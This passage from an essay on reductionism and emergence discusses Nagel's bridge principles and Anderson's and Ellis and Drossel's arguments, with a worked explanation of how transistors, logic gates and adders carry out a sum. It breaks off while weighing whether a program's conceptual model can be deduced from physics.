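# Whether the behaviour of software can be deduced from physics, and what follows for explaining AI models

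## Two meanings of reductionism

Reductionism is a family of views on which the subject matter of one science comes down to that of another, for example heat to the motion of molecules, or chemistry to the physics of atoms. Computers are an unusually clean test case because people design them, so nobody suspects an unknown force inside, and engineers can trace every switching event to a physical cause. Yet a program is usually about something, such as a chess position or a bank balance, and philosophers and physicists disagree over whether anyone could deduce that subject matter from physics. A similar question now comes up for neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Researchers can read all of a network's parameters (the numbers set during training and fixed in use) and activations (the numbers it computes internally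 for a given input), and still understand its behaviour poorly.

When a laptop running a chess program announces check, an engineer with the circuit diagram and a complete record of the voltages could explain every one of them. One transistor conducted because the voltage at its control terminal was high, that voltage was high because another transistor had switched off a moment earlier, and so on back to the last key press. The explanation would have no gaps, but it would not mention kings or check. Someone who had never heard of chess could read all of it without learning that a game was being played.

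The engineer and the chess player describe the machine at different levels. A level is a way of describing a system with its own objects and rules, such as electrons, logic gates, instructions or bank accounts. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, in which words combine into sentences by rules of grammar and sentences build up into literary works, but the notion of a romantic novel has meaning only at the top level. For computers, *Pancomputationalism*, by the philosopher Vincent Müller (2014), distinguishes a physical level, a syntactic level (the formal procedure the machine carries out) and a semantic level (what the symbols mean). Kings and check belong to the semantic level. They are part of the program's conceptual model, which consists of the objects, relations and rules that its author wrote it to represent.

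"Reductionism" can refer to two claims that are easily confused. Weak reductionism is the claim that everything at a higher level consists of lower-level things, that the lower-level facts determine the higher-level ones, and that nothing at the higher level conflicts with the lower-level laws. Strong reductionism is the further claim that someone could, at least in principle, deduce the higher-level concepts, laws and behaviour from the lower-level theory.

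The weak claim does not obviously imply the strong one. One reason is multiple realisability, which means that many different physical arrangements can carry the same higher-level state or program. The same chess program can be run on a laptop, on a phone, or by a person with pencil and paper. The physical state of the system running the program determines the position on the board, but many different physical states could produce that same position.

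Computers complicate even the weak claim. Müller denies that physics settles which computation a machine performs, because one physical process can count as two different computations, depending on its function or on how people interpret it. A standard example is a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0. A weak reductionist can answer by including physical facts beyond the machine itself. In another of Müller's examples, a physical duplicate of a Rembrandt would have only the value of a reproduction, but the difference in value presumably lies in further physical facts about who painted what. Likewise, the facts that determine what a program is about may include facts about its programmers and users as well as the chip.

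### The same positions under other names

Authors use the labels so differently that the same position can be called reductionism in one place and its denial in another. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson uses "reductionism" to mean weak reductionism, the belief that one set of fundamental laws controls all matter, including minds and bodies, and says of it "which I fully accept". Philosophers of mind who hold much the same view call themselves non-reductive physicalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, they accept that each particular mental event is a physical event but deny that mental *kinds*, such as pain, match up with physical kinds.

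Müller's "strong (type) reduction" is narrower than strong reductionism. It requires that each of two properties is present whenever the other is, as people say of temperature and kinetic energy, so that a statement about one can be replaced with a statement about the other and remain true. His weaker relation is supervenience, which means that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. Writers sometimes use "hard" instead of "strong", but "hard" has no agreed definition.

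"Emergence" is even more ambiguous. McKenzie defines it by novelty, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom lacks. This definition is compatible with deducing the shine from the atoms. McKenzie treats unpredictability and irreducibility as separate characteristics, which nobody has shown to be either necessary or sufficient for novelty. Philosophers commonly distinguish weak emergence, where a higher-level fact follows from the lower level in principle but is surprising or very laborious to derive, from strong emergence, where it does not follow even in principle. In *The Physics of Emergence* (2024), Bishop makes a related distinction between epistemological emergence, which reflects the limits of human calculation and explanation, and ontological emergence. His account of ontological emergence draws on the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who held that the parts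 and their interactions never determine or imply the emergent property.

Broad's position contradicts both weak and strong reductionism, while weak emergence contradicts neither. An intermediate view is that physics fixes every fact about the chess program, but nobody could deduce all of those facts from physics. Under many definitions this view counts as strong emergence, which makes it sound more mysterious than it is, since it posits no new forces and no exceptions to physical law.

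### Deriving one theory from another

The philosopher Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) gives the account of deduction between levels that most later writers either build on or attack. In Nagel's account, a reduction explains one theory by another, and it succeeds when the laws of the explained theory follow logically from the assumptions of the other. His worked example is the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas, *pV = kT*, where *p* is pressure, *V* volume, *T* absolute temperature and *k* a constant for the given mass of gas. The aim is to deduce this law from Newtonian mechanics, which has no term for temperature.

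| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Newton's laws of motion hold for molecules | premise from mechanics |
| The gas is a large number of identical, perfectly elastic spheres, tiny compared with the distances between them, which exert forces only on impact | supplied: a hypothesis about what gases are |
| A molecule is equally likely to be in any of the small cells into which one divides its possible positions and velocities | supplied: a statistical assumption |
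| Pressure is the average momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls | supplied: a stipulation |
| *pV = 2E/3*, where *E* is the kinetic energy of the molecules | deduced |
| *2E/3 = kT* | supplied: the bridge principle |
| *pV = kT* | deduced |

(Nagel calls *E* the mean kinetic energy. For the equation to balance it has to be the mean times the number of molecules, which changes nothing in the argument.)

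The sixth line is a bridge principle, a statement that links a higher-level term to lower-level ones. Without it, the derivation stops at an equation about kinetic energy, and further mathematics would not remove the need for it. Nagel's reason is the logical rule that a term cannot appear in the conclusion of a proof unless it appears in the premises. The rule has trivial exceptions, since any statement S implies "S or T", where T can mention anything. But such inferences would prove the opposite of the gas law just as readily, so they do not help prove the gas law. Nagel therefore requires both connectability, meaning that assumptions tie each new term to terms the lower-level theory already has, and derivability, meaning that the higher-level laws then follow.

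In Nagel's account, the sixth line comes from comparing the deduced equation with the gas law and seeing that they would match if temperature were proportional to kinetic energy. Physicists could make this comparison only because they already had thermometers and a gas law. They then looked for something in the mechanics that would fit the gas law.

Nagel considers whether the bridge principle records a connection of meaning, is a convention, or is a factual hypothesis. He rejects the first answer because people who say that the milk is at 10 °C are not saying anything about molecules, which they may never have heard of. He thinks the choice between the other two depends on how one sets out the theory. If the principle is the only link between the molecular theory and experiment, no measurement can test it and it works as a definition. If physicists can calculate the kinetic energy another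 way, for instance from the viscosity of the gas, they can check whether temperature is proportional to that energy.

Nagel argues that we still need the bridge principle as a hypothesis, even if "temperature" is now defined as mean kinetic energy and the principle is therefore true by definition. The Boyle–Charles law used the word in its older sense, which is tied to thermometers. A proof that uses the new sense yields a sentence that looks like the law but has a different content. To derive the original law, we must also assume that the two senses pick out the same states, and this assumption is the bridge principle.

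Multiple realisability is a problem for connectability. If a bridge principle has the form "A if and only if B", one can replace A with B wherever it occurs in a law. Nagel notes that this replacement fails if the principle has only the form "if B, then A", and the law will not in general follow. When many different arrangements can realise A, each gives only this one-way link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to restore the two-way link. One is to join all the realisers into a single long condition, "B₁ or B₂ or B₃ …", which may never end. The other is to make less general, local reductions, with one physical kind for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses.

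Nagel's critics also object that real reductions often correct the older theory instead of preserving it, and that some sciences, such as biology, have few theories tidy enough to be the conclusion of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the objection about correction as partly a misreading, and describes straightforward reductions as rare in any case. These objections count against Nagel's model as a description of how science proceeds, but they don't affect the logical point that a conclusion in new vocabulary needs a premise connecting the vocabularies.

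### Known laws, insoluble equations

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and all of chemistry were completely known. The only difficulty, he said in a passage Bishop quotes, was that applying them exactly "leads to equations much too complicated to be soluble". Bolotin explains why in *Limits of reductionism and the measurement problem* (2013). The quantum description of a set of interacting particles grows exponentially with their number, so each extra particle doubles the computing resources needed. For 300 particles with two possible states each, a full description takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, roughly a 2 followed by ninety zeros. Physicists have exact solutions for the hydrogen atom and a few other simple systems.

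Dirac's claim is strong reductionism, although he concedes that the calculations are too hard for people to do. On this view, a large enough computer could deduce chemistry from physics, and anything in chemistry that seems new seems so because people cannot do those calculations.

Anderson's 1972 article is the best-known objection to that picture by a physicist. He accepts that everything obeys the fundamental laws, but he denies the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who has those laws can start from them and rebuild the world. He arranges the sciences in a hierarchy in which the things chemists study obey the laws of many-body physics, the things molecular biologists study obey the laws of chemistry, and so on. He argues that each level still needs new concepts and as much invention as the one below.

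One of Anderson's examples is ammonia. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. Quantum mechanics implies that no stationary state of the molecule, meaning one that stays the same over time, has that lopsided shape. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and back about thirty billion times a second, and the true stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image. Anderson challenges the reader to predict this flipping from the laws alone, without using the idea of a pyramid. A reductionist could correctly answer that a big enough calculation would give the molecule's energy levels, and hence the frequency, without referring to a pyramid. But the calculation would not show that this frequency is the rate at which a pyramid turns inside out.

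His historical example is weaker. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, thirty years before anyone explained it. But someone eventually did, so the delay is evidence of how hard the problem was for people, not of what follows from the laws. Anderson wavers between calling such deductions hard and calling them impossible. He writes that deriving the football shape of some atomic nuclei from the laws would have been "extremely difficult", and a few lines later that it would have meant doing "two impossible things". Bishop reads him as an epistemological emergentist, and Anderson's comments from 2011 partly support that, since he stresses that higher-level concepts compress a brute-force calculation into ideas that a human mind can grasp as a whole. But he also says there that even an ideal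 computer could not deduce all the consequences from the descriptions of particle physics, which sounds like more than a remark about human minds.

### Four things "deduce" can mean

Much of the unclarity in Anderson, and in the arguments about software, comes from the word "deduce", which covers at least four different achievements.

*Prediction* is working out a system's next state from its present state and the laws. In *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2022) stresses that a system's past may determine its future even if nobody can predict it. He also counts a future as predictable when one can give the correct probabilities for it, so quantum chance alone does not make a system unpredictable. He lists the motion of the planets and the working of a reliable computer among the things people can predict almost fully, so the laptop is easy to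 predict in this sense.

*Derivation* means proving a higher-level law from lower-level ones, as in Nagel's example of the gas. It does not require prediction. Nobody knows where the individual molecules are, but the proof works without their positions because it uses a statistical assumption instead.

*Definition* means stating in lower-level terms what a higher-level concept applies to. In the easier version, people already have the concept and look for the physical condition that matches it, as they did with temperature. In the harder version, they start with only the lower-level description and have to arrive at the concept, with no thermometer to suggest that there is anything to look for. Finding a bridge principle the easier way does not show that anyone could have found it the harder way.

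*Explanation* here means an account a person can use to understand why something happened, foresee what a change would do, or repair a fault. Bishop reports that when Hedwig Born asked Einstein whether science could depict simply everything, he answered that it was conceivable but would be no use, like presenting a Beethoven symphony as a graph of air pressure. The graph would be no use even though it recorded all of the sound. On Nagel's account, this fourth achievement is hardly distinct from derivation, and Brittan (1970) describes a tradition in which explaining a law, deriving it and reducing it share one logical structure. But a derivation whose bridge principle had a billion clauses would have that structure without being an account anyone could use.

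Strong reductionism is a claim about what is possible in principle. It requires prediction, derivation and definition, but not an explanation that people can use. Someone who simulates the laptop transistor by transistor and gets the right pattern on the screen has predicted the chess move but has not yet defined check. No human could read through such a simulation, but that is not an argument against strong reductionism, since it doesn't require a usable explanation.

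## How quantum theory explains a computer's operations

The physical explanation of a computer starts with the electrons in a silicon crystal and ends with a line of code such as `c = a + b`. One small sum is enough to illustrate every step. An adding circuit receives the patterns 0011 and 0101 as high and low voltages and outputs the pattern 1000. In binary, these patterns represent 3, 5 and 8, but the physics is the same whether or not anyone reads them as numbers.

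### From a crystal to a switch

An electron in an isolated atom can have only certain energies. When atoms form a crystal, each of these energies spreads into a band of very closely spaced ones. Some bands are separated by a gap, a range of energies that no electron in the perfect crystal can have. These bands and gaps follow from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for an electron in a repeating lattice of ions. The solutions are waves that extend through the whole crystal, each with an energy in one of the bands.

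Another quantum law, the exclusion principle, allows at most two electrons in each of these wave states. Silicon has four outer electrons per atom, which exactly fill one band (the valence band) and leave the next band up (the conduction band) empty. A full band carries no current, because for every electron moving left another moves right, and an ordinary voltage cannot change this balance when the electrons have no free states to move into. The gap between silicon's two bands is about 1.1 electronvolts, more than forty times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature. Heat lifts only about one electron across it for every five trillion atoms, so pure silicon conducts very poorly.

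Manufacturers change silicon's conductivity by doping it, which means adding a few atoms of another element. Phosphorus has five outer electrons. Four of them take part in bonds, and the fifth needs very little energy to reach the conduction band. One phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms raises the number of conduction electrons by a factor of about five million. Boron has only three outer electrons, so it leaves an empty place, or hole, in the valence band. Neighbouring electrons can move into the hole, which then moves through the crystal as if it were a positive charge. Silicon with extra electrons is called n-type, and silicon with extra holes is called p-type.

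The switches in a processor are field-effect transistors. In an n-channel transistor, two n-type regions, the source and the drain, lie a short distance apart in p-type silicon. A control terminal, called the gate (not to be confused with a logic gate), sits above the space between them on a thin insulating layer. With no voltage on the terminal, depletion layers, which contain almost no free charges, separate the two n-type regions, and no current flows. A positive voltage attracts electrons to the silicon surface under the insulator, and above a threshold voltage they form a conducting channel. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), the mathematician George Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel state this as a rule: if the control voltage is above the threshold, current flows, and otherwise it does not. A p-channel transistor has the opposite doping throughout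 and conducts when its control voltage is low.

None of this would work without quantum theory. In classical physics an electron can have any energy, so there would be no gap, and no reason why silicon should conduct so much worse than copper or why one phosphorus atom in a million should matter. But classical ideas enter the calculation well before it reaches a working transistor. Ellis and Drossel trace the steps from a single quantum equation for all the ions and electrons, which contains only their kinetic energies and electrical attraction and repulsion. Physicists then treat the ions as localised objects and assume that the electrons adjust instantly to the ions' positions. They drop the repulsion between electrons, leaving an equation for one electron at a time, which yields the bands. To calculate a current, they treat electrons as small particles that collide at random with impurities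 and lattice vibrations. For the depletion layers, they use classical electrostatics, with electron densities from statistical physics.

To work out how a circuit of transistors behaves, an engineer needs little more than the transistors' curve relating control voltage to current and the capacitance of the wires. A wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) at 1 volt holds the charge of about 6,000 electrons, enough for circuit theory to treat charge as a continuous quantity. Quantum theory is needed again when parts become very thin. Electrons can tunnel through an insulating layer about a nanometre thick, getting past a barrier they don't have the energy to climb, and designers have to allow for the leakage.

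### From a switch to a sum

Four transistors make a NAND gate, a circuit whose output is low only when both its inputs are high. Suppose the supply is at 1 volt and ground at 0 volts. Two p-channel transistors, side by side, join the output to the supply, so either can make the connection alone. Two n-channel transistors, one after the other, join the output to ground, so the connection needs both. Input A goes to the control terminals of one transistor of each type, and input B goes to those of the other two.

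| Input A | Input B | Path to supply | Path to ground | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | conducts | blocked | 1 V |
| 0 V | 1 V | conducts | blocked | 1 V |
| 1 V | 0 V | conducts | blocked | 1 V |
| 1 V | 1 V | blocked | conducts | 0 V |

The input voltages need not be exact. If an input is at 0.1 volts instead of 0, the output is still very close to what the table gives, so small errors do not build up from one gate to the next. An engineer can therefore ignore the transistors and work from the table. Ellis and Drossel call this black boxing, after the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, and distinguish it from averaging over lower-level details, as one does to get the temperature of a gas. Other circuits would give the same table, so the gate is also an example of multiple realisability.

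NAND gates alone are enough to build a circuit for any table of this sort. Nine of them make a full adder, which adds one column of two binary numbers. Its three inputs are a digit from each number and the carry from the column to the right. It outputs a sum digit and a carry to the column on the left. The sum output is high when an odd number of inputs are high, and the carry output is high when at least two are. Four full adders in a row can add 0011 and 0101. That takes 36 NAND gates, or 144 transistors, though practical designs use fewer.

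| Column | Digit of 0011 | Digit of 0101 | Carry in | Sum out | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rightmost | 1 V | 1 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 V |
| second from right | 1 V | 0 V | 1 V | 0 V | 1 V |
| third from right | 0 V | 1 V | 1 V | 0 V | 1 V |
| leftmost | 0 V | 0 V | 1 V | 1 V | 0 V |

The sum outputs, in the order the digits are written, are 1, 0, 0 and 0 volts, or 1000. They take time to reach this pattern because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. If all the carry wires start at 0 volts and every column is equally fast, the outputs go through 0110, 0100 and 0000 before settling at 1000. Each change happens because particular transistors start or stop conducting.

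### From a sum to a line of code

The adder's output lasts only as long as its inputs, so the computer also needs circuits that store digits. One common memory cell contains two inverters. An inverter is a two-transistor circuit whose output is the opposite of its input. Each inverter's output is the other's input. If the first output is high, the second is low, which keeps the first high, and the reverse arrangement is just as stable. Two more transistors connect the cell to wires that can force it into either state. The cell's state depends on the last digit written to it, so the cell's design alone does not determine it.

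A processor's instructions are also patterns in memory cells. In a simple invented machine, 01000110 might be an instruction to add. Its first two digits, 01, go to a decoder, a group of gates whose "add" wire goes high only for that pair. The remaining pairs, 00, 01 and 10, select registers, which are small sets of memory cells inside the processor. These pairs switch on the transistors that connect registers 0 and 1 to the adder and the adder's output to register 2. Another register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. A clock, a voltage that alternates between high and low at a steady rate, times the cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction and executes it. The clock has to be slow enough for the adder's output to settle.

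Someone who writes `c = a + b` leaves the choice of these patterns to a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler assigns memory cells to a, b and c and produces something like four instructions, which load a's cells into register 0, load b's cells into register 1, put the sum in register 2, and store register 2 in c's cells. If a's cells hold 0011 and b's cells hold 0101, c's cells will then hold 1000.

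Programs can also branch. Bubblesort, for example, sorts a list by comparing neighbouring items and swapping any two that are in the wrong order. In the processor, each comparison produces a high or low voltage, which determines whether the program counter moves on to the next instruction or takes a different address. The later flow of electrons therefore depends on the result of the comparison.

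### Whether programs act on electrons

Every voltage in this example has a physical cause. Ellis and Drossel still deny that physics explains the computer fully, because they think that programs act downwards on electrons. Their argument starts from the control voltage *V(t)* on each transistor at time *t*, which the instructions in memory set by way of the decoder and the rest of the circuit. This voltage adds a term to the Hamiltonian, the energy expression from which quantum theory calculates how a system changes:

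*H_V(t) = Σᵢ eV(rᵢ, t)*

Here *e* is the electron's charge and *rᵢ* is the position of electron *i*. The added term changes the potential in which the electrons move, and so determines whether they can flow. Since *V(t)* varies as the program runs, the electrons' initial state does not determine what they do later. Ellis and Drossel trace *V(t)* back to the logic of the program. They conclude that an algorithm, which is abstract, has physical effects, and that physics is not causally complete.

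They count something as a cause if it makes a difference. If someone had loaded a program that computes the airflow over a wing instead of one that plays chess, different currents would have flowed through the same hardware. Ellis (2012) uses a similar test in *Recognising Top-Down Causation* and adds an argument from multiple realisability. The same program can run on transistors, electrical relays or hydraulic valves, and he takes this to show that the program's logic determines the result, since the result does not depend on which physical parts carry it out.

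The premise about *V(t)* is true of a single transistor. The state of the electrons inside it isn't enough to predict whether it will be conducting a nanosecond later, because that also depends on a voltage that comes from elsewhere. But once *V(t)* is given, the Schrödinger equation has a definite solution, as it does for a constant voltage, and leaves nothing about the evolution for a program to determine. A system in a prescribed changing potential can gain or lose energy, but it still evolves unitarily, so no information is lost and the earlier and later states each determine the other. Ellis (2024), in *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective*, is therefore mistaken to claim that a potential that changes over time makes the evolution non-unitary.

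*V(t)* is the output of another circuit, whose inputs come from further circuits, and so on back to the memory cells that hold the instruction. A physicist who describes the whole processor and its memory no longer has to treat *V(t)* as something from outside. The main reply to Ellis and Drossel is that the stored program is itself a physical state, so a complete physical description of the machine already contains it. Suppose that an instruction beginning with 10 means "subtract" in the invented machine. To turn the addition into a subtraction, someone must change the voltages in two memory cells, and every later difference in the currents follows from that change. The difference-making test cannot show that the program rather than the voltages was the cause, because nobody can change the stored program without changing the voltages.

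Ellis and Drossel discuss much the same objection, raised by an anonymous referee. They agree that every relevant abstract variable has a physical counterpart, but they maintain that the logic drives the physics. Their example is a cash machine, where the amount you can withdraw depends on your balance and on a limit agreed with your bank. The balance may be stored in the bank's computers as the polarisation of some material in a memory device. They point out that if you and the bank agree on a new limit, different electrons flow. That is true, but the new limit affects the machine only after someone has entered it, and typing is a physical process too.

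The cash machine example is better evidence for a claim about explanation. The withdrawal limit is a more useful explanation of the machine's refusal to pay out than the polarisation of its memory, because the machine would still have refused with a different kind of memory. A weak reductionist can accept that and still hold that the physical facts determine the refusal.

### Emergence at one moment and over time

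Ellis and Drossel distinguish synchronic supervenience, in which a system's lower-level state fixes its higher-level state at the same time, from diachronic supervenience, in which the lower-level state fixes the higher-level state at a later time. They accept that synchronic supervenience holds for computers. In the adder, the voltages on the four output wires at a given moment fix the pattern at that moment.

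They reject the second claim as a general rule, but agree that if the program and all its data are already in memory, and nothing else comes in, the outcome is determined from then on. In the sum, for example, once the four instructions and the patterns 0011 and 0101 are in place, the physical state of the machine fixes the 1000 that it will produce. In an interview for the series Why Are We Here?, Ellis makes a similar concession. He says that if he copied the wiring and the state of every electronic gate into another computer, it would do the same things at the high level, and that to that extent the reductionist picture is correct. But he argues that the gates can only have come to be in those states from the top down.

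His reply is therefore about what happens before the program is in place and what comes in while it runs. Ellis and Drossel say that a computer's state before someone loads a program does not determine that the program will later be in memory. Their other examples involve input. An automatic aircraft landing system takes in wind speeds that depend on turbulence, which can be chaotic. A programmer could also make a program branch according to when a radioactive atom decays, which nobody can predict even in principle. As for where programs come from, they say that no law of physics necessarily produces the logic of Bubblesort and that it is far too improbable to have appeared by chance.

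Loading a program and landing an aircraft show that a computer is an open system, meaning that things outside it can affect it. But the weak reductionist's claim is about the physical world, which includes the person at the keyboard and the air around the aircraft. Turbulence makes prediction harder, but as Kalai stresses, whether we can predict the future is a different question from whether the past determines it. Radioactive decay is a more serious case, because on the standard understanding of quantum theory nothing in the earlier state fixes when the atom decays. This refutes the claim that the physical state always determines the later higher-level state. But the program does not fix the time of the decay either, so adding its logic to the physics would not fill the gap. Quantum theory gives the probability of a decay at each time, and these probabilities determine how likely the program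 is to take each branch.

Ellis and Drossel are right that physics does not produce Bubblesort if "physics" means only the laws. The laws do not produce Mount Everest either, because they describe how one state leads to another but don't specify which state the world is in. Likewise, the laws allow the memory cell to be in either of two equally stable states. Ellis wrote in 2012 that the output depends on the laws of physics, the structure of the computer, the software and the data. In a running machine, the last three are present as arrangements of matter and charge, so they are part of the physical state. To show that something besides physics was at work, Ellis and Drossel would need a case in which the same laws and the same total physical state, including the machine's surroundings, gave different probabilities for the output, and none of their examples does this.

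### The exchange in *Physics Today*

Ellis (2005) had already made the general argument, for people as well as machines, in *Physics and the Real World*, an article in *Physics Today*. He imagines an extraterrestrial who knows physics and watches a game of chess. The visitor would be puzzled that some pieces move only diagonally, because the explanation lies in the rules of chess and the players' intentions, and no physical theory includes either as a variable. Ellis concludes that physics makes chess games possible but does not causally determine them. He also finds it absurd that random fluctuations in the early universe could have made the *Mona Lisa* inevitable. But a physicist who thinks the laws are complete need not believe this, because if some quantum events are truly random, the early universe left many different histories possible.

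The following March, the magazine printed two critical letters and Ellis's answers. Gentile (2006), in *Physics, reductionism, and the real world*, replies to Ellis's complaint that complete reductionism is untestable. He argues that reductionism has worked every time anyone has been able to test it, so it is reasonable to infer that it always works. He compares the idea that it stops working at some level to the theory that marbles are "grue", meaning blue before 2006 and green afterwards. Every marble seen so far fits that theory, but nothing supports its extra assumption that the colour changes.

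Ellis (2006) answers that reductionism passes its tests only when physicists exclude the real world, and that it cannot predict a chess player's next move. He also says there is evidence for a boundary, which he places at supramolecular chemistry, the study of how molecules join into larger structures. He thinks history and context matter as much as physics at and above that level. It isn't obvious which side of this boundary a silicon chip falls on. His chess example is also much weaker for a program than for a human player, because someone with a complete record of the machine's state could calculate its next move. Engineers run calculations like this when they simulate a circuit before manufacturing it. But they usually start from models of individual transistors, so their success directly supports the part of the chain from transistors upward, not the part that begins with the Schrödinger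 equation.

In the other letter, Rauschenfels (2006) argues that a ballistic missile flies as it does because of its performance characteristics and program instructions, and could not have done anything else. He treats the instructions as part of the physical system, as the stored-program reply does. Ellis answers that physics is not deterministic at its foundations. This is a fair objection to the word "determinate" in the letter, but it does not show that the instructions are anything beyond the missile's physical state. A later blog post, Why Evolution Is True's *Another paper claiming (but failing) to give evidence for libertarian free will* (2020), makes the related complaint that Ellis's views on the brain confuse whether something is predictable with whether physics determines it.

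### Drawing a wider boundary

The replies so far all widen the system to include whatever acts on it from outside, such as the circuit that supplies a transistor's voltage or the programmer who writes a computer's program. Ellis's 2024 paper gives a reason to think that this widening has a limit. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so adding two of its solutions gives another solution, but computers and living things behave in non-linear ways. Ellis infers that no single wave function (the quantum description of a system's state) covers a whole cat, a whole brain or the universe, and that there are only local wave functions, each valid in a limited domain, which fit together like the maps in an atlas.

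This inference is weak, because a linear equation for the wave function can produce non-linear behaviour in measured quantities. The quantum equation for a pendulum is linear, yet the average position of a heavy pendulum follows the ordinary non-linear equation very closely. Ellis also appeals to wave function collapse, the process that gives a quantum measurement one definite result. He and Drossel have proposed that a system's physical surroundings cause collapse. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about measurement, so the proposal may be right. But those surroundings are physical things, such as heat baths and detectors, so such a law would add to physics without giving the algorithm any influence beyond that of the voltages that carry it. The stored-program reply also doesn't require a wave function for the whole machine, because classical circuit theory already gives the processor's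 next state from its present voltages and inputs.

*Quantum systems other than the Universe*, by the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024), also gives a positive reason to widen the boundary. Wallace agrees with Ellis that physicists hardly ever model the whole universe and that many systems they model are not isolated. He thinks what matters is whether a system is *autonomous*, meaning that we can work out its future (or the probabilities for it) from its own present and past states and a few general facts about its surroundings. A pollen grain jostled by a fluid is autonomous because the only facts we need about the fluid are general ones, such as its temperature. Two of three similar stars that orbit one another are not autonomous, because predicting their motion requires keeping track of the third. By this definition, a single transistor in a working processor is not autonomous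 either, because its behaviour depends on a constant stream of voltages from elsewhere.

Wallace defends four working principles, which he jokingly calls dogmas:

1. If a system's evolution is not unitary, the reason is that it interacts with something else.
2. To account for the interaction, physicists should model a larger system that includes both.
3. They can treat that larger system as unitary.
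4. Its behaviour should ultimately follow from a short list of known microscopic theories. One of them is the quantum mechanics of nuclei and electrons, including their response to background electric fields.

Electrical resistance is a good test of these principles, because Ellis and Drossel point out that conduction in a transistor is irreversible, while the basic quantum equation for the ions and electrons is not. Wallace explains how irreversible behaviour can come from a larger reversible system. Let *ρ* be the quantum state of the part one is interested in, such as the conduction electrons, and let everything else, such as the vibrating lattice, be its environment. In outline, and in units that leave out Planck's constant, the exact equation is

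*dρ/dt = −i[H, ρ] + M + C*

The first term is ordinary unitary evolution, with a Hamiltonian *H* that the environment may have altered. The memory term *M* represents how the system's past affects it through the environment. *C* depends on the initial correlations between the system and the environment. If the environment settles down much faster than the system changes, *C* soon becomes negligible and *M* depends only on the system's recent past. In many cases, *M* depends to a good approximation only on the present state. The result is an irreversible equation for the system alone, even though the larger system evolves reversibly.

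Wallace defends the principles by citing their record of success. Physicists have used this approach to derive quantitative results about how materials respond to disturbances, how excited atoms decay and how superconductors behave, and experiments have confirmed them. He allows for exceptions where physicists expect to find new laws, such as in the study of dark matter. He also leaves one difficulty open. The derivation assumes that the system and its environment do not start out with delicate correlations that would stop the environment from settling down. The time-reversed version of this assumption cannot also hold for the final state, or the irreversibility would disappear. So the equations alone do not explain why resistance heats a chip and never cools it, and physicists still disagree about whether the assumption about the starting state comes from the early universe, from how people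 prepare systems, or from somewhere else.

Ellis and Drossel would say that Wallace is too generous about what counts as a derivation. They quote the physicist Anthony Leggett, who called derivations of solid-state physics from microscopic principles alone "almost all bogus". Leggett's example is Ohm's law, that current is proportional to voltage. As far as he knew, nobody had come close to deriving it without extra assumptions, ones they would almost certainly not have thought of without already knowing the result they wanted. Wallace's fourth principle allows for extra assumptions, since it lets physicists restrict a system's state, for example by fixing its temperature. Nagel's derivation of the gas law also required physicists to supply several premises.

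Leggett's point is therefore a good objection to the idea that someone could derive the transistor from the Schrödinger equation without knowing what to look for. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the adder's electrons and ions, as the manufacturer arranged them, are enough to produce the voltages for 1000.

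## The argument that a program's conceptual model cannot be deduced from physics

The electrons and ions in the adder are enough to produce the voltages for 1000. It is a further question whether anyone could work out from them that the pattern stands for eight, or that the eight is the balance of a bank account. One argument concludes that nobody could, however much physics they knew:

1. Quantum theory, together with a computer's physical state, explains every operation the computer carries out.
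2. A program's conceptual model contains terms, such as "checkmate", "employee" and "balance", that do not occur in physics.
3. A statement containing these terms follows from physics only with the help of bridge principles that link them to physical terms.
4. Physics does not provide those bridge principles. The terms have no definition in physical vocabulary, what a program's symbols refer to depends on things outside the machine, and the same physical operations fit more than one conceptual model.
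5. Therefore nobody can deduce a program's conceptual model from physics, even though physics explains every operation of the machine.

This version of the argument combines points from several authors. The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman comes close to making the whole argument in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002). He accepts that physical events can determine what happens in a virtual machine, by which he means a machine made of software, such as a chess program, word processor or operating system. But he argues that if physics cannot define the concepts that describe the virtual machine's behaviour, nobody can derive that behaviour from physical laws by logic or mathematics, even with a physical description of the computer.

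Ellis and Drossel's argument needs programs to move electrons, but Sloman's does not. *Supervenience and Implementation* (Sloman 1998) already held that virtual machines have causal powers although the physical machine has no causal gaps. His later paper explains how both can be true. People who find this impossible, he says, treat causation as a kind of fluid, so that if physics has all of it, none is left for software. If causal claims are instead claims about what would happen under various conditions, one event can have several sets of sufficient conditions, some physical and some not.

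The first three premises are fairly safe. The first does not depend on quantum theory in particular. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, doubts that quantum mechanics has any special bearing on disputes about reductionism, and a classical theory of circuits would work equally well here. The third premise is Nagel's requirement of connectability. The conclusion is also compatible with some ambitious forms of reductionism. Kalai uses the term "hard reductionism" for the view that some method could in principle deduce every *physical* principle or theory from quantum mechanics, and the rules of chess are not a physical theory.

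The fourth premise is the contentious one, partly because "physics" in it could mean the laws alone, the laws plus the state of the machine, or the laws plus the physical state of everything, including programmers and users. In 1900 the logician Alessandro Padoa described how to prove that a set of terms cannot define another term, by finding two cases in which everything the set describes is the same but the other term applies differently. Each of the three reasons in the fourth premise comes with a pair of cases like this, and what each pair proves depends on how much of the physics is the same in both cases.

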